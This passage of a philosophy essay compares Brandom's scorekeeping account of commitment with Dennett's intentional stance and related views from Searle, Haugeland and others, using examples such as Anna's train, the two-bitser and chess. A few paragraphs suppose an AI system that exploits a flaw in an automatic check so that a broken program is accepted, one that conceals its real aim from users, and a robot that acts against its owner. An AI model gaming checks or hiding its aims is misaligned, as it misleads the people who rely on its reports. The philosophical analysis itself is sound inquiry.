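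An entitlement is a right to a commitment. A speaker usually has it by default until someone raises a good objection. She can then defend her claim with a further reason, or refer the objector to the person she heard it from.

Commitments and entitlements are connected to one another. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, lists the three connections that Brandom uses:

- Some inferences preserve commitment. Anyone committed to the sky's being red is committed to its not being blue, whether or not she has thought about it.
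- Some preserve only entitlement. If a match is dry, that is a good reason to claim that it will light when struck, but someone who also knows that the match is extremely cold may have a better reason to deny it.
- Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.

Brandom holds that "the sky is red" entails "the sky is not blue" because nobody can be committed to the first without being committed to the second. Most people would instead explain the commitment by the entailment. Brandom hopes to use his approach to explain what every claim means by its place in a network of reasons, without starting from a relation between words and the things they stand for.

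Brandom calls keeping track of all this "scorekeeping," an idea he adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared conversation to baseball. Each participant in a conversation keeps a score for everyone, including herself. The scores can differ, and unlike in baseball, none of them is official.

### Anna's train

Suppose Anna tells Ben that she will be on the five o'clock train. Ben attributes that commitment to her and works out what follows. She is committed to being at the station by five and to not being in town at half past. He is also entitled to conclude that she will be home for dinner, although a breakdown on the line could still make that false. If he tells their daughter this and she asks how he knows, he can refer her to Anna.

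Anna then buys a ticket for a film that starts at three and sends Ben a photo of it. She has misread the listing and thinks the film ends at half past four, but Ben knows it ends at six. He takes the purchase to show she intends to stay to the end. When he tells her when it ends, she returns the ticket.

| Step | Anna's score, kept by Ben | Anna's score, kept by Anna | Ben's score, kept by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
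| Anna says she will be on the train | Committed to catching it, and entitled | Committed to catching it, and entitled | Nothing new |
| Ben draws the consequences and tells their daughter | Also committed to being at the station by five | Unchanged, as she has not thought about the details | Committed to Anna's being home for dinner, and entitled because Anna said so |
| Anna buys the film ticket | Committed to the train and to a film that ends at six; cannot be entitled to both | Committed to the train and the film; entitled to both | Still committed to what he told their daughter, but no longer entitled |
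| Ben tells Anna when the film ends, and she returns the ticket | Committed to the train, and entitled | Committed to the train, and entitled | Committed and entitled again |

After Anna buys the ticket, Ben could correctly say either that she plans to see a film that ends at six, or that she plans to see a film that, she thinks, ends at half past four. In the first description Ben relies on his own commitments about the film, and in the second he relies on what Anna would acknowledge. Brandom uses this difference to explain the sensitivity to wording that troubled Quine. The man hopes that Jones will marry his sister, and only someone who knows that Jones is the Mad Strangler would describe this as hoping that she will marry the Mad Strangler.

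Ben found out which plan mattered more to Anna by pointing out the conflict and seeing which one she gave up. An engineer could similarly try to find out whether the AI system wants a working program or merely an accepted one, by telling it about the flaw in the automatic check and seeing whether it withdraws a broken program that the check has accepted. But this would reveal a commitment, and not just a reaction, only if the system can undertake commitments. The case of the model asked to stand by its answer covers whether language models keep score in the way this requires.

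### Umbrellas, neckties and gossip

Anna's statement about the train concerns something she is going to do. In the fourth chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom treats an intention as a practical commitment, or a commitment to act. As with a belief, other people can ask for reasons for it and draw conclusions from it. But they can't adopt an intention just by taking someone's word, as they can a belief. Ben may conclude from Anna's announcement that she will be on the train, but the announcement gives him no reason to catch it himself.

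Brandom gives three examples of reasoning that ends in an intention, using "shall" to mark the practical commitment. In the first, a person reasons that only opening her umbrella will keep her dry, so she shall open it. In the second, a man reasons that he is a bank employee going to work, so he shall wear a necktie. In the third, a person reasons that repeating some gossip would harm someone to no purpose, so she shall not repeat it.

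Brandom thinks the umbrella reasoning is good as it stands. On a common view, which Davidson held, it is missing a premise about desire, because the fact that an umbrella keeps off the rain gives nobody a reason to open one unless she wants to stay dry. On Brandom's account, someone who accepts the reasoning will usually accept similar reasoning, such as "Only waiting in the car will keep me dry, so I shall wait in the car." When she says "I want to stay dry", she expresses her endorsement of this pattern. Brandom thinks "if" works the same way. Someone already willing to infer from the rain that the streets will be wet can state that inference by saying "if it rains, the streets will be wet".

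The umbrella reasoning is good only for people who prefer to stay dry. The other two examples show why Brandom doesn't want every practical inference to rest on a desire. The bank employee may hate neckties, but his reasoning is good for anyone who holds such a job, and he could make the pattern explicit by saying that bank employees ought to wear neckties. The reasoning about gossip is meant to be good for everybody, whatever their jobs or preferences.

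For Brandom, then, "it wants to pass the test" would mean that the system endorses a pattern of reasoning in which the fact that an action is needed to pass the test counts as a reason for doing it. This is a much stronger claim than that its actions tend to lead to passed tests. The system would have to treat some considerations as reasons for acting and others as reasons against, and other speakers would have to be able to challenge it on them. The necktie example also suggests that a system might work towards passing tests because that is its assigned job, in which case "it ought to pass the test" would describe the reasoning better than "it wants to".

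### A failed prediction and a breach

Suppose Anna announces every Friday that she will be on the five o'clock train, and she misses it three weeks in a row. A predictor starts out 95% confident that she wants to catch it. Assume that someone who wants to catch the train succeeds nine times in ten, and someone who doesn't care catches it two times in ten. The predictor's confidence should fall to about 70% after one miss, about 23% after two, and less than 4% after three. By then it makes sense to stop attributing the goal and to predict that she will miss the train again next Friday.

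Ben can accept all of these figures and still hold that Anna was committed to catching the train on each of the three Fridays. Her absences give him grounds to complain, without showing that he was wrong to attribute the commitments. In his score, Anna has three breaches and owes him an explanation for each. For the predictor, the same absences are evidence that she never had the goal.

The figures do affect Ben's score, but mainly the entitlements he records. After three misses, he is no longer entitled to infer from Anna's word that she will be home for dinner, and he may tell her that she has no right to announce it again. If she announces it anyway, she still undertakes a fourth commitment, even though nobody expects her to keep it.

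This overstates the contrast. Dennett does not withdraw a goal after every failure, as the 70% figure shows. He can also attribute a goal along with a weakness, as with the boy who wants to give the right change but forgets to carry a digit. If Anna runs to the station every Friday and arrives at three minutes past five, we can predict her behaviour very well by assuming that she wants to catch the train but always underestimates the walk. Dennett would find it hard to defend attributing this goal to her only if she showed no sign of trying.

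Like Dennett, Brandom needs agents who mostly do what they intend. He holds that an agent must be disposed to act on the practical commitments she acknowledges. If someone never did anything she said she would do, her listeners would after a while have no reason to treat her "I shall" as announcing an intention, and she would not count as an agent who keeps breaking her commitments. But when Anna occasionally fails to do what she said she would, Dennett counts the failure against a description of her, while Brandom counts it against Anna herself.

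Intentions also raise a difficulty that promises don't. Anna can usually drop a plan without wronging anyone. If she had only meant to catch the train, had told nobody and had then changed her mind, it would be strange to accuse her of a breach. The example works well because telling Ben comes close to promising him. Brandom could answer that even a private plan constrains her to some extent. While she still acknowledges it, staying in the cinema at five is a mistake by her own standards. To stay without making that mistake, she has to give up the plan, not just fail to carry it out.

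The accounts differ further when someone lies. Suppose Anna never meant to take the train but told Ben she would, so that he would not ask about her evening. The predictor correctly concludes that she never had the goal. Ben is also correct that her words committed her, just as the shilling committed the drunken recruit. But she acted on a different intention, which he could not enter in his score until he saw the cinema ticket. Someone worried that an AI system is concealing its aim needs to discover that aim, and a score based on the system's public statements may be a poor guide to it. The score is still useful for settling what the system's users are entitled to complain about if it turns out to have misled them.

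### Laurier's doubt

All this assumes that being committed is a matter of what someone ought to do, which Laurier questions. Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to traditional obligation and permission, and suggests that being committed to an act could mean not being entitled to omit it. But an obligation to do something implies permission to do it, whereas people often have commitments to which they are not entitled. The suggested definition also fails because it implies that Anna, whose commitments to the train and the film are incompatible, is entitled neither to catch the train nor to skip it. Brandom accepts that someone with two incompatible commitments may still be entitled to one of them.

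Laurier also doubts that commitments provide reasons. If a man has said that he will kill his neighbour, he is committed to doing so in Brandom's sense, but it hardly follows that he has a reason to do it, at least in the sense in which people have reasons for what they are entitled to do. Brandom can accept this, since he separates commitment from entitlement so that a person can have one without the other. A harmful goal would then be a commitment to which the agent is not entitled. But if the man changes his mind and leaves his neighbour alone, it seems perverse to score him as having broken a commitment.

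Laurier's most damaging point is that the inference about the sky does not determine what anyone ought to do. Someone committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue, but this is not something she ought to do, because on Brandom's definition she could not possibly have the first commitment without the second. She can still refuse to acknowledge the second, which would be irrational if she acknowledged the first. Laurier therefore proposes to replace Brandom's relations between statuses with relations between entitlements and acknowledgements of commitments.

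The repair may make Brandom's account circular, because he set out to explain intentionality in terms of commitments, and acknowledging something looks like an act with intentionality of its own. He would have to show that people can acknowledge a commitment in practice before they have any beliefs, perhaps as the villagers do when they hold out a leaf. The repaired account still handles Anna's case fairly well, since she acknowledged her commitment to the train out loud. It gives less support to the commitments that Ben worked out on her behalf. If Laurier is right, "you have to be at the station by five" has force because it would be irrational for Anna to acknowledge the plan while refusing to acknowledge what it requires.

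### Turner's doubt

The sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner makes the more basic objection that norms implicit in practices do not exist, or at least explain nothing. Reinikainen began his dissertation believing that Brandom had solved most of the major problems in the philosophy of language. He reports that Turner's work persuaded him to abandon the idea of implicit norms completely, and that for a time he found only views close to those of Quine, Dennett and Davidson at all plausible.

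The hut illustrates this doubt. A visiting anthropologist can record that the villagers carry leaves, expect others to carry them and hit those who don't, and she can explain how children pick up these habits. She can then predict everything that happens at the hut, and adding that there "really is" a norm seems to explain nothing more. If Brandom's supporter replies that this leaves out the difference between a deserved beating and a mistaken one, the anthropologist can add that the villagers regret some beatings and not others.

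A defender of Brandom can apply the argument to the anthropologist's own report, which she offers as correct and supported by her evidence. If correctness is only a matter of what people expect and regret, that is true of her report too, and she seems unable to say that it is better than a careless one. This reply shows at most that people who make claims can't avoid treating some of them as correct, not that correctness is a further fact that explains what they do. Reinikainen found Turner's case against this kind of reply devastating.

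Reinikainen also criticizes where Brandom's justifications stop. When someone keeps asking what supports a norm, the answers can go round in a circle, stop at something unsupported or continue forever. This problem, known as Agrippa's trilemma, applies directly to Brandom's view that there are norms all the way down. Reinikainen grants that Brandom's approach offers a principled answer to the puzzle about addition, but he rejects the approach because he thinks Brandom has no adequate answer to the trilemma.

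Turner's objection matters less if we only want to know whether Ben may complain, since Ben, Anna and everyone they know will go on treating announcements as binding, whatever the explanation. It matters a great deal to the claim that having a goal consists in having a commitment. If talk of commitments only describes people's habits and expectations, then someone who could predict those habits well enough would miss nothing by leaving commitments out.

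### Dogs and infants

As Haugeland acknowledged, accounts like Brandom's leave out animals. A dog waiting by its bowl and a baby reaching for a toy haven't announced anything, and nobody can ask them for their reasons.

In the 2018 lectures, Brandom draws a sharp line between sapience, the understanding that consists in using concepts, and the mere sentience that humans share with many animals without language. A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and may do so as reliably as a child, but it has no idea what follows from something's being red or what would count against it. The dog, too, responds reliably to its bowl without undertaking any commitment. People can still find it useful to describe the dog as wanting dinner, but Brandom thinks the content of that description depends on the people who give it. His criticism of Dennett, discussed with the coin machine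 case, starts from this idea.

Infants pose another problem because they grow into scorekeepers, yet the circularity that worries Hutto and Satne makes it hard to see how they could begin. The hut example offers part of an answer, since its villagers respond to one another's acts as correct or incorrect without having any language. A child could learn to do the same before she can make a claim. Adults also treat children as having said and meant things well before the children can defend them, and the children gradually learn to do what adults already credit them with doing. On this view, there need not be a particular day when a child first has a belief.

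That reply makes the dog harder to dismiss. If responding to correction is a step towards having intentions, a dog that has learned to wait for permission before eating has taken something like that step. Hunger also explains the dog's behaviour at least as well as it explains Ben's in front of the fridge. The most plausible way to keep Brandom's account is to restrict it, as Hutto and Satne do when they separate simple directedness from beliefs and claims that can be true or false. The dog would then still want its dinner, but not in the sense in which Anna intends to catch her train.

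Nothing in Brandom's account requires a scorekeeper to be alive, and he lists the prospects of artificial sapience in computers that feel nothing among the topics his approach should clarify. A machine could in principle have commitments without having feelings. But because there is a sense of "want" that requires no commitments, a machine that could not undertake any might still want to pass a test in something like the way a dog wants its dinner, and it could do a lot of damage trying to pass.

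## A coin machine moved to Panama: where borrowed meaning ends

Some American soft-drink machines contain a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. Dennett and Haugeland call it a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is an old American name for a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a physical state, which they label Q, and the customer gets a drink. We naturally say that Q means "this is a US quarter", and that the device makes mistakes, since it also enters Q for some metal slugs and sometimes rejects a genuine quarter.

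The physics alone doesn't make these responses mistakes. A good slug puts the device into Q by the same laws as a quarter. Someone who knew only how the mechanism worked could call it a detector of quarters and good slugs, and say that it accepted the slug correctly. It counts as a quarter detector because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters. Better engineering would not change this. The owners could fit a sensor that rejects today's slugs, but someone could then make better slugs, and eventually another improvement would cost more than it saved.

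### The same state, a different coin

Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. People can tell the two coins apart by their designs, but a standard vending machine can't. A drinks company could take a two-bitser out of an American machine and install it in Panama without changing it. The device would respond to every object as before, but different responses would count as mistakes.

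| Object inserted | What the device does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Mistake | Correct |
| Good slug | Accepts it | Mistake | Mistake |

It is less clear when the change happens. Suppose the device has worked in the United States for ten years, its counter stands at 1,435,792, and nobody resets it before the flight. When the first Panamanian customer inserts a quarter-balboa, the device might be identifying the coin correctly, or it might be mistaking it for a US quarter, as it would have been in the United States.

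Dennett's answer follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains what a thing is for by what it was selected to do. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct, whatever the counter shows. If someone shipped it to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but its later acceptances are about quarter-balboas once local people notice that the device is useful and put it to work.

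On this answer, a state's meaning can change while everything inside the device stays the same. Examining the parts would not show what the state means, because a device built for the Panamanian government could match the American one in every detail.

In Panama, the franchise holder wants a quarter-balboa detector and picks the device for that reason, so one decision settles what the device is for. The AI system that keeps rewriting a program until an automatic check accepts it is a harder case. Suppose its makers wanted working programs but trained it by strengthening whatever led the check to accept its programs. Exploiting a flaw in the check is a mistake, like accepting a slug, if the system's goal depends on what its makers wanted, but a success if the goal depends on what the training selected. The Panamanian example does not help us choose between these views, because the franchise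 holder selected the device for what he wanted it to do.

### Jones and the schmorses

Most people can accept this because they don't think a coin detector really means anything. Its states borrow their meaning from people, so that meaning changes when people change their minds about what the detector is for. Dennett claims that the same rules apply to people.

He imagines a man, Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then takes Jones to a planet that has schmorses where Earth has horses. Only trained biologists with special apparatus can tell the two animals apart. The local people call schmorses "horses", so Jones's use of the word "horse" when he talks to himself doesn't show which animal he means. When Jones sees a schmorse, he may be mistaking it for a horse, or he may rightly believe, for the first time, that he is seeing a schmorse.

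Philosophers such as Fodor and Searle hold that there is a fact about which belief Jones has, even if nobody could ever discover it. Dennett thinks that once we know Jones's history, surroundings and behavior, there is nothing left to discover, just as there is no hidden fact about the two-bitser's first day in Panama.

Unlike the two-bitser, Jones can answer when somebody tells him about schmorses and asks what he thought he saw, and this difference may matter. If he says "I took it for a horse, so I was wrong", he corrects himself, whereas people can only replace the two-bitser or put it to another use. Dennett could reply that Jones's answer is more behaviour to interpret, and that it may express a decision he has only just made. But this reply treats Jones's view of his own mistake as evidence for other people's interpretations, and Brandom would want to give Jones's view more authority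 than that.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's best-known argument that people are like the two-bitser appears in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. He thought philosophers had made little progress in explaining mental representation because an unacknowledged difference of outlook divided them into two schools. In the essay, he tries to make that difference explicit with a story about a robot.

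Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule. She can't rely on her descendants to guard it and keep it powered for hundreds of years. She could install the capsule permanently in a well-supplied place, but the supplies might run out or the place might become dangerous. A safer plan is to build a large robot that carries the capsule around. She will be unconscious, so the robot will have to find energy, notice dangers and plan for situations she could not foresee. Other people's robots may be looking for the same fuel, so hers will also have to judge when to cooperate with them and when to distrust them.

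By the usual reasoning about machines, the robot has no goals of its own. It looks for fuel only because its owner wanted to survive. On this reasoning, its goals remain borrowed even if it becomes so independent that it makes a deal with another robot and acts against its owner's interests.

Dennett then compares human beings to the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins described bodies as survival machines for genes. Genes can't look for food or avoid predators, but natural selection has produced bodies that do both and so carry the genes into the future. Dennett concludes that if the robot's goals are borrowed because its design serves its owner's survival, then ours are borrowed too, because our design serves our genes' survival. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) quotes him as saying that the genes, not we, are "the Unmeant Meaners".

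Many philosophers dismissed this as too radical. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett says their response astonished him, because the biology behind the argument was not controversial. But someone can accept the biology and still reject the conclusion. The robot's owner wanted to survive before she built the robot, whereas genes have no wants, so it is hard to say whom humans could have borrowed their goals from.

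The origin of a goal may also have little to do with whose goal it is. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm, and she decides to become a dentist. Her parents' plan explains why she exists, but nobody would call her ambition theirs. If her origin does not make her goals borrowed, neither does the robot's. On this view the robot has goals of its own, whereas Dennett concludes that our goals are borrowed too. The view still supports his case against Searle, who cannot dismiss a machine's goals merely because somebody built the machine for a purpose.

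### What natural selection explains

Nanay raises a biological objection. He says a computer's intentionality is derived because it is explained by something outside the computer, namely its programmer's design. Human intentionality would be derived in the same way only if natural selection explained, at least in part, why we have the minds we do. Some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains why organisms have the traits they have.

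Elliott Sober argues for this denial with the example of a small family. An animal is born with a useful new trait because of a random mutation, and her brother is born without it. The brother dies young, and the sister has a daughter who inherits the trait. The daughter has it because of her mother's mutation and ordinary inheritance, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Sober argues that selection eliminated the uncle but does not explain why the niece has the trait.

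Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when its effects accumulate. An eye needs many mutations, each of which is useful only in animals that already have the earlier ones. When selection spreads an early improvement through a population, the next mutation has many more chances to occur in an animal that can benefit from it. Human minds presumably evolved through many such steps, so their origin seems much more like that of eyes than like the niece's single mutation.

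Neander's reply seems good enough for Dennett, who needs only a partial explanation of why human beings in general have minds. But Nanay is right that Dennett relies on a disputed claim in the philosophy of biology. Nanay also points out that an outside explanation is necessary for derived intentionality but not sufficient, and the case of the farmers' daughter illustrates why.

### Brandom's argument against Dennett

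Brandom reaches a different conclusion about borrowed goals in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, under the heading "The Stance Stance". This is his name for Dennett's strategy of explaining what it is to have beliefs and desires by explaining what it is to treat something as having them. The six steps below set out his argument, with Dennett's chess computer as the example.

1. Anyone who attributes beliefs and desires to the computer is already saying what it ought to do. If it wants to win and believes that taking the knight will cost it a rook, it ought to leave the knight alone. This attributes a normative status to the computer.
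2. By itself, the attribution predicts nothing, because things don't always do what they ought to do. Dennett gets a prediction by adding the assumption that the computer is rational and will therefore mostly do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do.
3. On Dennett's account, the computer wants to win if treating it in this way reliably predicts its moves.
4. Only an interpreter can treat something in this way. The woman playing against the computer has to think about it, credit it with a goal and draw conclusions, and all of these are exercises of intentionality.
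5. The computer's goal can therefore be understood only through the intentionality of someone who might interpret it, which makes the goal derivative.
6. Dennett's account takes the interpreter's intentionality for granted, so it does not explain intentionality in general.

If we explain the woman's intentionality in the same way, we start a regress. She would want to win because a spectator could usefully interpret her as wanting to win. The spectator's interpretation then needs explaining, which requires someone who could interpret the spectator. We never reach anyone whose thoughts could explain all the others.

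Searle argues that the regress stops at the individual. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compares three statements. "I am thirsty" reports an intrinsic state, which the speaker has regardless of what anyone else thinks. The French sentence "J'ai soif" means "I am thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because the lawn only behaves in some ways as though it were thirsty. Searle would say that a chess computer wants to win in much the same figurative sense.

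Searle's argument about machines comes from an earlier thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do. He thinks brains produce intentionality through their particular biology, much as stomachs digest food. On this view the regress ends in the brain, but the view doesn't explain how brain tissue makes a thought be about horses rather than schmorses.

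Brandom agrees that the regress has to stop somewhere, and he stops it at the community, whose members interpret one another. Ben and Anna, for example, attribute commitments to each other. Each person's intentionality is borrowed in the sense that it depends on how others treat her, but their intentionality also depends on how she treats them, so no outside interpreter is needed. Original intentionality therefore belongs to communities, not individuals.

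Brandom denies that an individual could have norms alone, because he thinks a norm must allow a difference between being right and seeming right. If a solitary creature were the only judge of its own performances, whatever seemed right to it would be right. One could object that a castaway can find and correct an error in yesterday's diary. But she can do this because today's judgement is independent of yesterday's, so she treats her earlier self somewhat as Anna treats Ben. The example suggests that Brandom needs at least two points of view that can correct each other, and that he has to explain why they can't belong to one person at different times.

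### Does the argument work?

Dennett has a good reply to the claim that the computer's goal is derivative, because he treats how well the intentional stance would work as an objective fact. We may have to mention interpreters to explain that fact, but it doesn't follow that the computer gets its goal from them. Similarly, a rock on the far side of the moon is visible even if nobody ever sees it. We have to mention creatures that can see to explain what "visible" means, but the rock doesn't get its visibility from them.

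The two-bitser's owners decide what it detects, so if they change their minds, an acceptance that used to be correct becomes a mistake. Unlike the two-bitser's owners, the chess computer's opponent can't change its goal by changing her mind. If she decides that it wants to lose, she will predict its moves badly. Brandom's argument shows that both cases involve interpreters, but not that both goals are borrowed in the same way.

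It is also doubtful that taking something like the intentional stance requires intentionality. Traditional chess programs predict their opponents' moves by assuming that they will choose good ones. Such a program works out its opponent's best reply, then its own best answer, and so on. This is very close to Dennett's recipe. If we can explain how the program does this without crediting it with thoughts, the regress might end in mere calculation.

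Brandom can answer that the program calculates what its opponent will do without treating the opponent as having any reason to do it. If the opponent blunders, the program takes the piece, but its calculation doesn't need the idea that the opponent should have played something else. This seems right, but it weakens Brandom's claim that taking the stance always involves attributing a normative status, since the program predicts its opponent's moves without attributing one. Dennett could say that "ought" is merely a convenient word for the result of the calculation.

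The regress may be less serious than it looks. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett discusses an argument that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there were any mammals, there would have to be infinitely many, but there have been only finitely many. The argument fails because mammals descend from animals that were less and less like mammals the further back we go, and there was no first mammal. Dennett can explain interpreters in the same way, tracing them back to simpler creatures and eventually to processes that interpret nothing.

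One objection to Brandom's solution is that it replaces an endless series with a circle. If Anna's thoughts depend on Ben's and Ben's depend on Anna's, neither seems able to start thinking. Some circles like this are harmless. A banknote has value because each person accepts it expecting that others will too, and nobody needs a reserve of value that is independent of other people's acceptance. But people who accept banknotes already have expectations, and Brandom has to describe his community's practices without assuming that its members already think. He therefore starts with villagers who respond to one another at the door of a hut.

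### Reasons before anyone could give them

Dennett responded to *Making It Explicit* in "The Evolution of 'Why?'", a 2010 essay in the collection *Reading Brandom*. He wanted an evolutionary explanation of how the practice of asking for reasons could have arisen. He thinks that nature contained reasons long before any creature could give one. A tree has a reason to drop its leaves before winter, although it can't state that reason. On this view, Brandom's community developed late, so Brandom cannot treat it as the place where norms begin.

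Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* examines a later version of this account, which Dennett published in 2014. Before there was life, there were cycles such as the tides, the seasons and thousands of repeating chemical reactions. Membranes protected some chemical cycles from chance collisions that would have disrupted them. Some of the resulting things were better than others at lasting and reproducing, and from then on there were reasons why their parts were arranged as they were. Dennett uses this history against people who think Darwin removed purpose from nature, and against philosophers who put reasons in a separate realm that science can't reach. He calls the second group's subject "Pittsburgh normativity", after the university where Brandom teaches.

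Rouse accepts that living things can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody imposes on them, because they either keep themselves and their lineages going or they don't. But he denies that this gives them reasons with any definite content. Suppose a prairie dog dives into its hole when the shadow of a child's kite passes over. The philosopher Robert Cummins says it has mistaken the kite for a predator. Haugeland replies that one could equally say it made no mistake about what was there and is simply easily spooked. Natural selection gives no grounds for choosing between these descriptions, since an animal that fit either one would survive equally often.

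Natural selection gives us even less basis for deciding what a honeybee is looking for. A bee that has steered by the sun for days will accept a green triangle in its place, although the triangle is more than thirty times as wide in its field of view. One could say that the bee mistakes the triangle for the sun, or that it has only ever looked for something bright and fairly small in the sky. We can ask the two-bitser's owners which coin they care about, but natural selection shaped the bee, so there is no one to ask whether it is meant to track the sun.

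Dennett would not regard this as a defect, since he never expected a deeper fact about what the bee's state means. The examples are a bigger problem for the idea that we get our meanings from our genes. If selection doesn't settle whether the prairie dog is mistaken or merely nervous, it can't have supplied the distinction people draw between believing that a horse is outside and believing that something horse-shaped is. Rouse thinks people became able to draw such distinctions when they developed language and began to put their reasons into words, and that this justifies a sharper divide between people and other animals than Dennett allows. Rouse still wants an evolutionary explanation of that divide, and he treats language as part of the environment that early humans made for themselves and then adapted to.

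Brandom can accept much of this. His distinction between a parrot that says "red" and a child who understands the word still holds if the child's abilities evolved from simpler ones. We can also explain how people came to give reasons without showing which reasons are good. But the evolutionary account helps with one of his difficulties, because it implies that the villagers at the hut can have aims, and succeed or fail at them, before they have any commitments.

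### The theorist outside the hut

Brandom's solution faces a problem like the one he raises for Dennett. He says the villagers treat one another as having normative statuses, but a theorist has to interpret their noises and blows that way. If the villagers have intentionality only because a theorist interprets them as keeping score, then their intentionality comes from outside the community after all, and Brandom's theorist is in the same position as the woman at the chessboard.

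Brandom replies that the content of the interpretation matters. The woman interprets the computer as wanting to win, but not as interpreting anybody. The theorist interprets the villagers as interpreting one another, so on this interpretation their statuses come from their own activity, not the theorist's. This difference is real but doesn't settle the matter, because a novel can describe people who make up their own minds, and their independence still exists only because an author wrote about it.

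Chapter 9, the last in *Making It Explicit*, returns to the problem. *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism* (Lauer 2009) argues that the whole book depends on this chapter, although Brandom claims to have finished the main work much earlier. Keeping score isn't enough to show that people are talking, because football players do it too. A pass to a teammate changes what other players may do, but it isn't a claim that could be true or false. To make such claims, the players would need norms that everyone could be wrong about.

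Lauer illustrates the gap with a thought experiment that Haugeland developed. Some early humans have built-in tendencies to copy one another and to discourage anyone who behaves differently. Their behaviour becomes and stays uniform, and in a thin sense they have norms. But they can't all be wrong about a norm, because the norm is whatever they all do. Lauer compares them to hens that maintain a pecking order.

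Brandom tries to fill the gap with the kind of score Ben keeps for Anna, which separates what she acknowledges from what he thinks follows from it. Everyone keeps such a score for everyone else, so everyone treats a person's real commitments as something that the person, or even the whole group, could get wrong. On this account, objectivity comes from the structure of the practice and doesn't require a view from outside every perspective.

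An observer may think the players' norms only appear to be objective. When the players distinguish what Anna thinks from what is really so, the observer sees only a difference between Anna's attitudes and Ben's.

Lauer gives two reasons to distrust the observer's conclusion. If the observer is right, the players are under the illusion that they are thinkers, but it makes no sense to suppose that someone could have that illusion without thinking. Also, a visitor from space who watched us in the same detached way would see only our attitudes, and he would be wrong to decide that we never say anything. Lauer concludes that more detail about the practice will never satisfy the observer, who has to start taking part, which Lauer calls "going native". When the observer asks what a speaker's claim commits him to, she must use her own judgement about what follows from what, and she is then keeping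 score like everyone else.

Some critics have accused Brandom of reducing norms to behaviour, and others of explaining norms by assuming them. Lauer thinks both charges miss what Brandom can claim to do. Someone can say exactly what counts as a correct serve in tennis without hitting a ball, and the description neither replaces the game nor uses the game to explain itself. Similarly, Brandom can describe what people have to do to count as saying something without telling us what they say. Lauer compares the observer's position to a diving platform in the middle of a swimming pool, where nobody can swim but which gives the best view of the pattern the swimmers make.

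This makes Brandom's position more coherent, but it weakens his argument against Dennett. On Lauer's reading, only someone who takes a certain attitude towards a group can see whether it really has thoughts, and that attitude sounds very much like a stance. Dennett says something similar about the Martians who predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers but miss that he is ordering shares.

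Taking part also can't guarantee intentionality. A child can talk to her doll, attribute promises to it and scold it for breaking them. The obvious explanation of her mistake is that her attributions don't help anyone understand or predict anything the doll does. Brandom could use a stricter requirement. Lauer cites his view that a thing has intentionality in the full sense only if its practices must be described in intentional terms, not merely if they can be. This excludes the doll and the thermostat. But to apply it to an unfamiliar case, we have to find out whether a simpler description would do just as well, and Dennett would ask the same question about a lectern.

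### How much the two men share

Dennett and Brandom agree on more than the argument about the regress suggests. Both explain having beliefs and desires through the practice of attributing them. Both think these attributions depend on rational connections, so nobody could have just one belief and nothing that followed from it. They also reject Searle's view that brain tissue has a special power to give thoughts their meaning, and they hold that what a machine is made of doesn't decide whether it can think.

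Dennett and Brandom disagree about whose attributions count. For Dennett, the interpreter may be a passer-by who has no dealings with the system. For Brandom, the interpreter must be able to hold the system to its goal, and the system must be able to hold the interpreter to commitments in return. A chess computer playing alone in a locked room can therefore have a goal in Dennett's sense, but to have one in Brandom's sense it would need to deal with someone entitled to object when it made a bad move.

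## A chess player who will not accept an illegal move: Haugeland on responsibility

Haugeland also thought that playing good moves was not enough to give a chess computer thoughts. He focused on how a player treats the pieces, unlike Brandom, who looked at how players treat one another.

### Two bishops on dark squares

Suppose a chess player returns to her game after a break and finds Black's two bishops on c5 and d6, which are both dark squares. Either bishop could have reached its square legally, but not both. Black starts with one bishop on a light square and one on a dark square, and bishops move only diagonally, so each stays on squares of one colour. A pawn that crosses the board can become an extra bishop, but all eight black pawns are still on the board.

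The player stops and looks again, in case the second bishop is really on d7 and someone has put it down carelessly. If it is on d6, she checks the written record of the game and asks her opponent whether he moved it. If nothing explains the position, she may decide that the game isn't chess but a variant whose rules nobody has told her.

A typical chess program would take the same position as a list of pieces and squares and search for a good move. It would also reject a user's attempt to slide a bishop sideways, so refusing illegal moves is not enough to distinguish the woman from the machine. But the program doesn't check whether it has misread the board. If someone edited its table of moves so that bishops could slide sideways, it would play the new game as readily as the old one, whereas she would say that they had stopped playing chess.

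### Standards, skills and commitment

In "Truth and Rule Following", written for *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland distinguishes standards that only regulate things from standards that also make them what they are. A speed limit regulates cars, which would exist without it, but the rules of chess also make a piece a bishop. A coin can replace a lost bishop if the players move it as one. Haugeland calls such standards constitutive because they fix what can count as an object or event in a domain. They include more than the written rules. For example, nobody could play chess if bishops drifted across the board by themselves, though no rule forbids it.

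A chess player needs two kinds of skill. Her mundane skills let her recognise the pieces, move them and notice that her king is in check. Her constitutive skills let her tell whether what she has noticed accords with the standards of chess. She has to recognise bishops to spot an illegal arrangement of them, and there would be no bishops to recognise without the game of chess.

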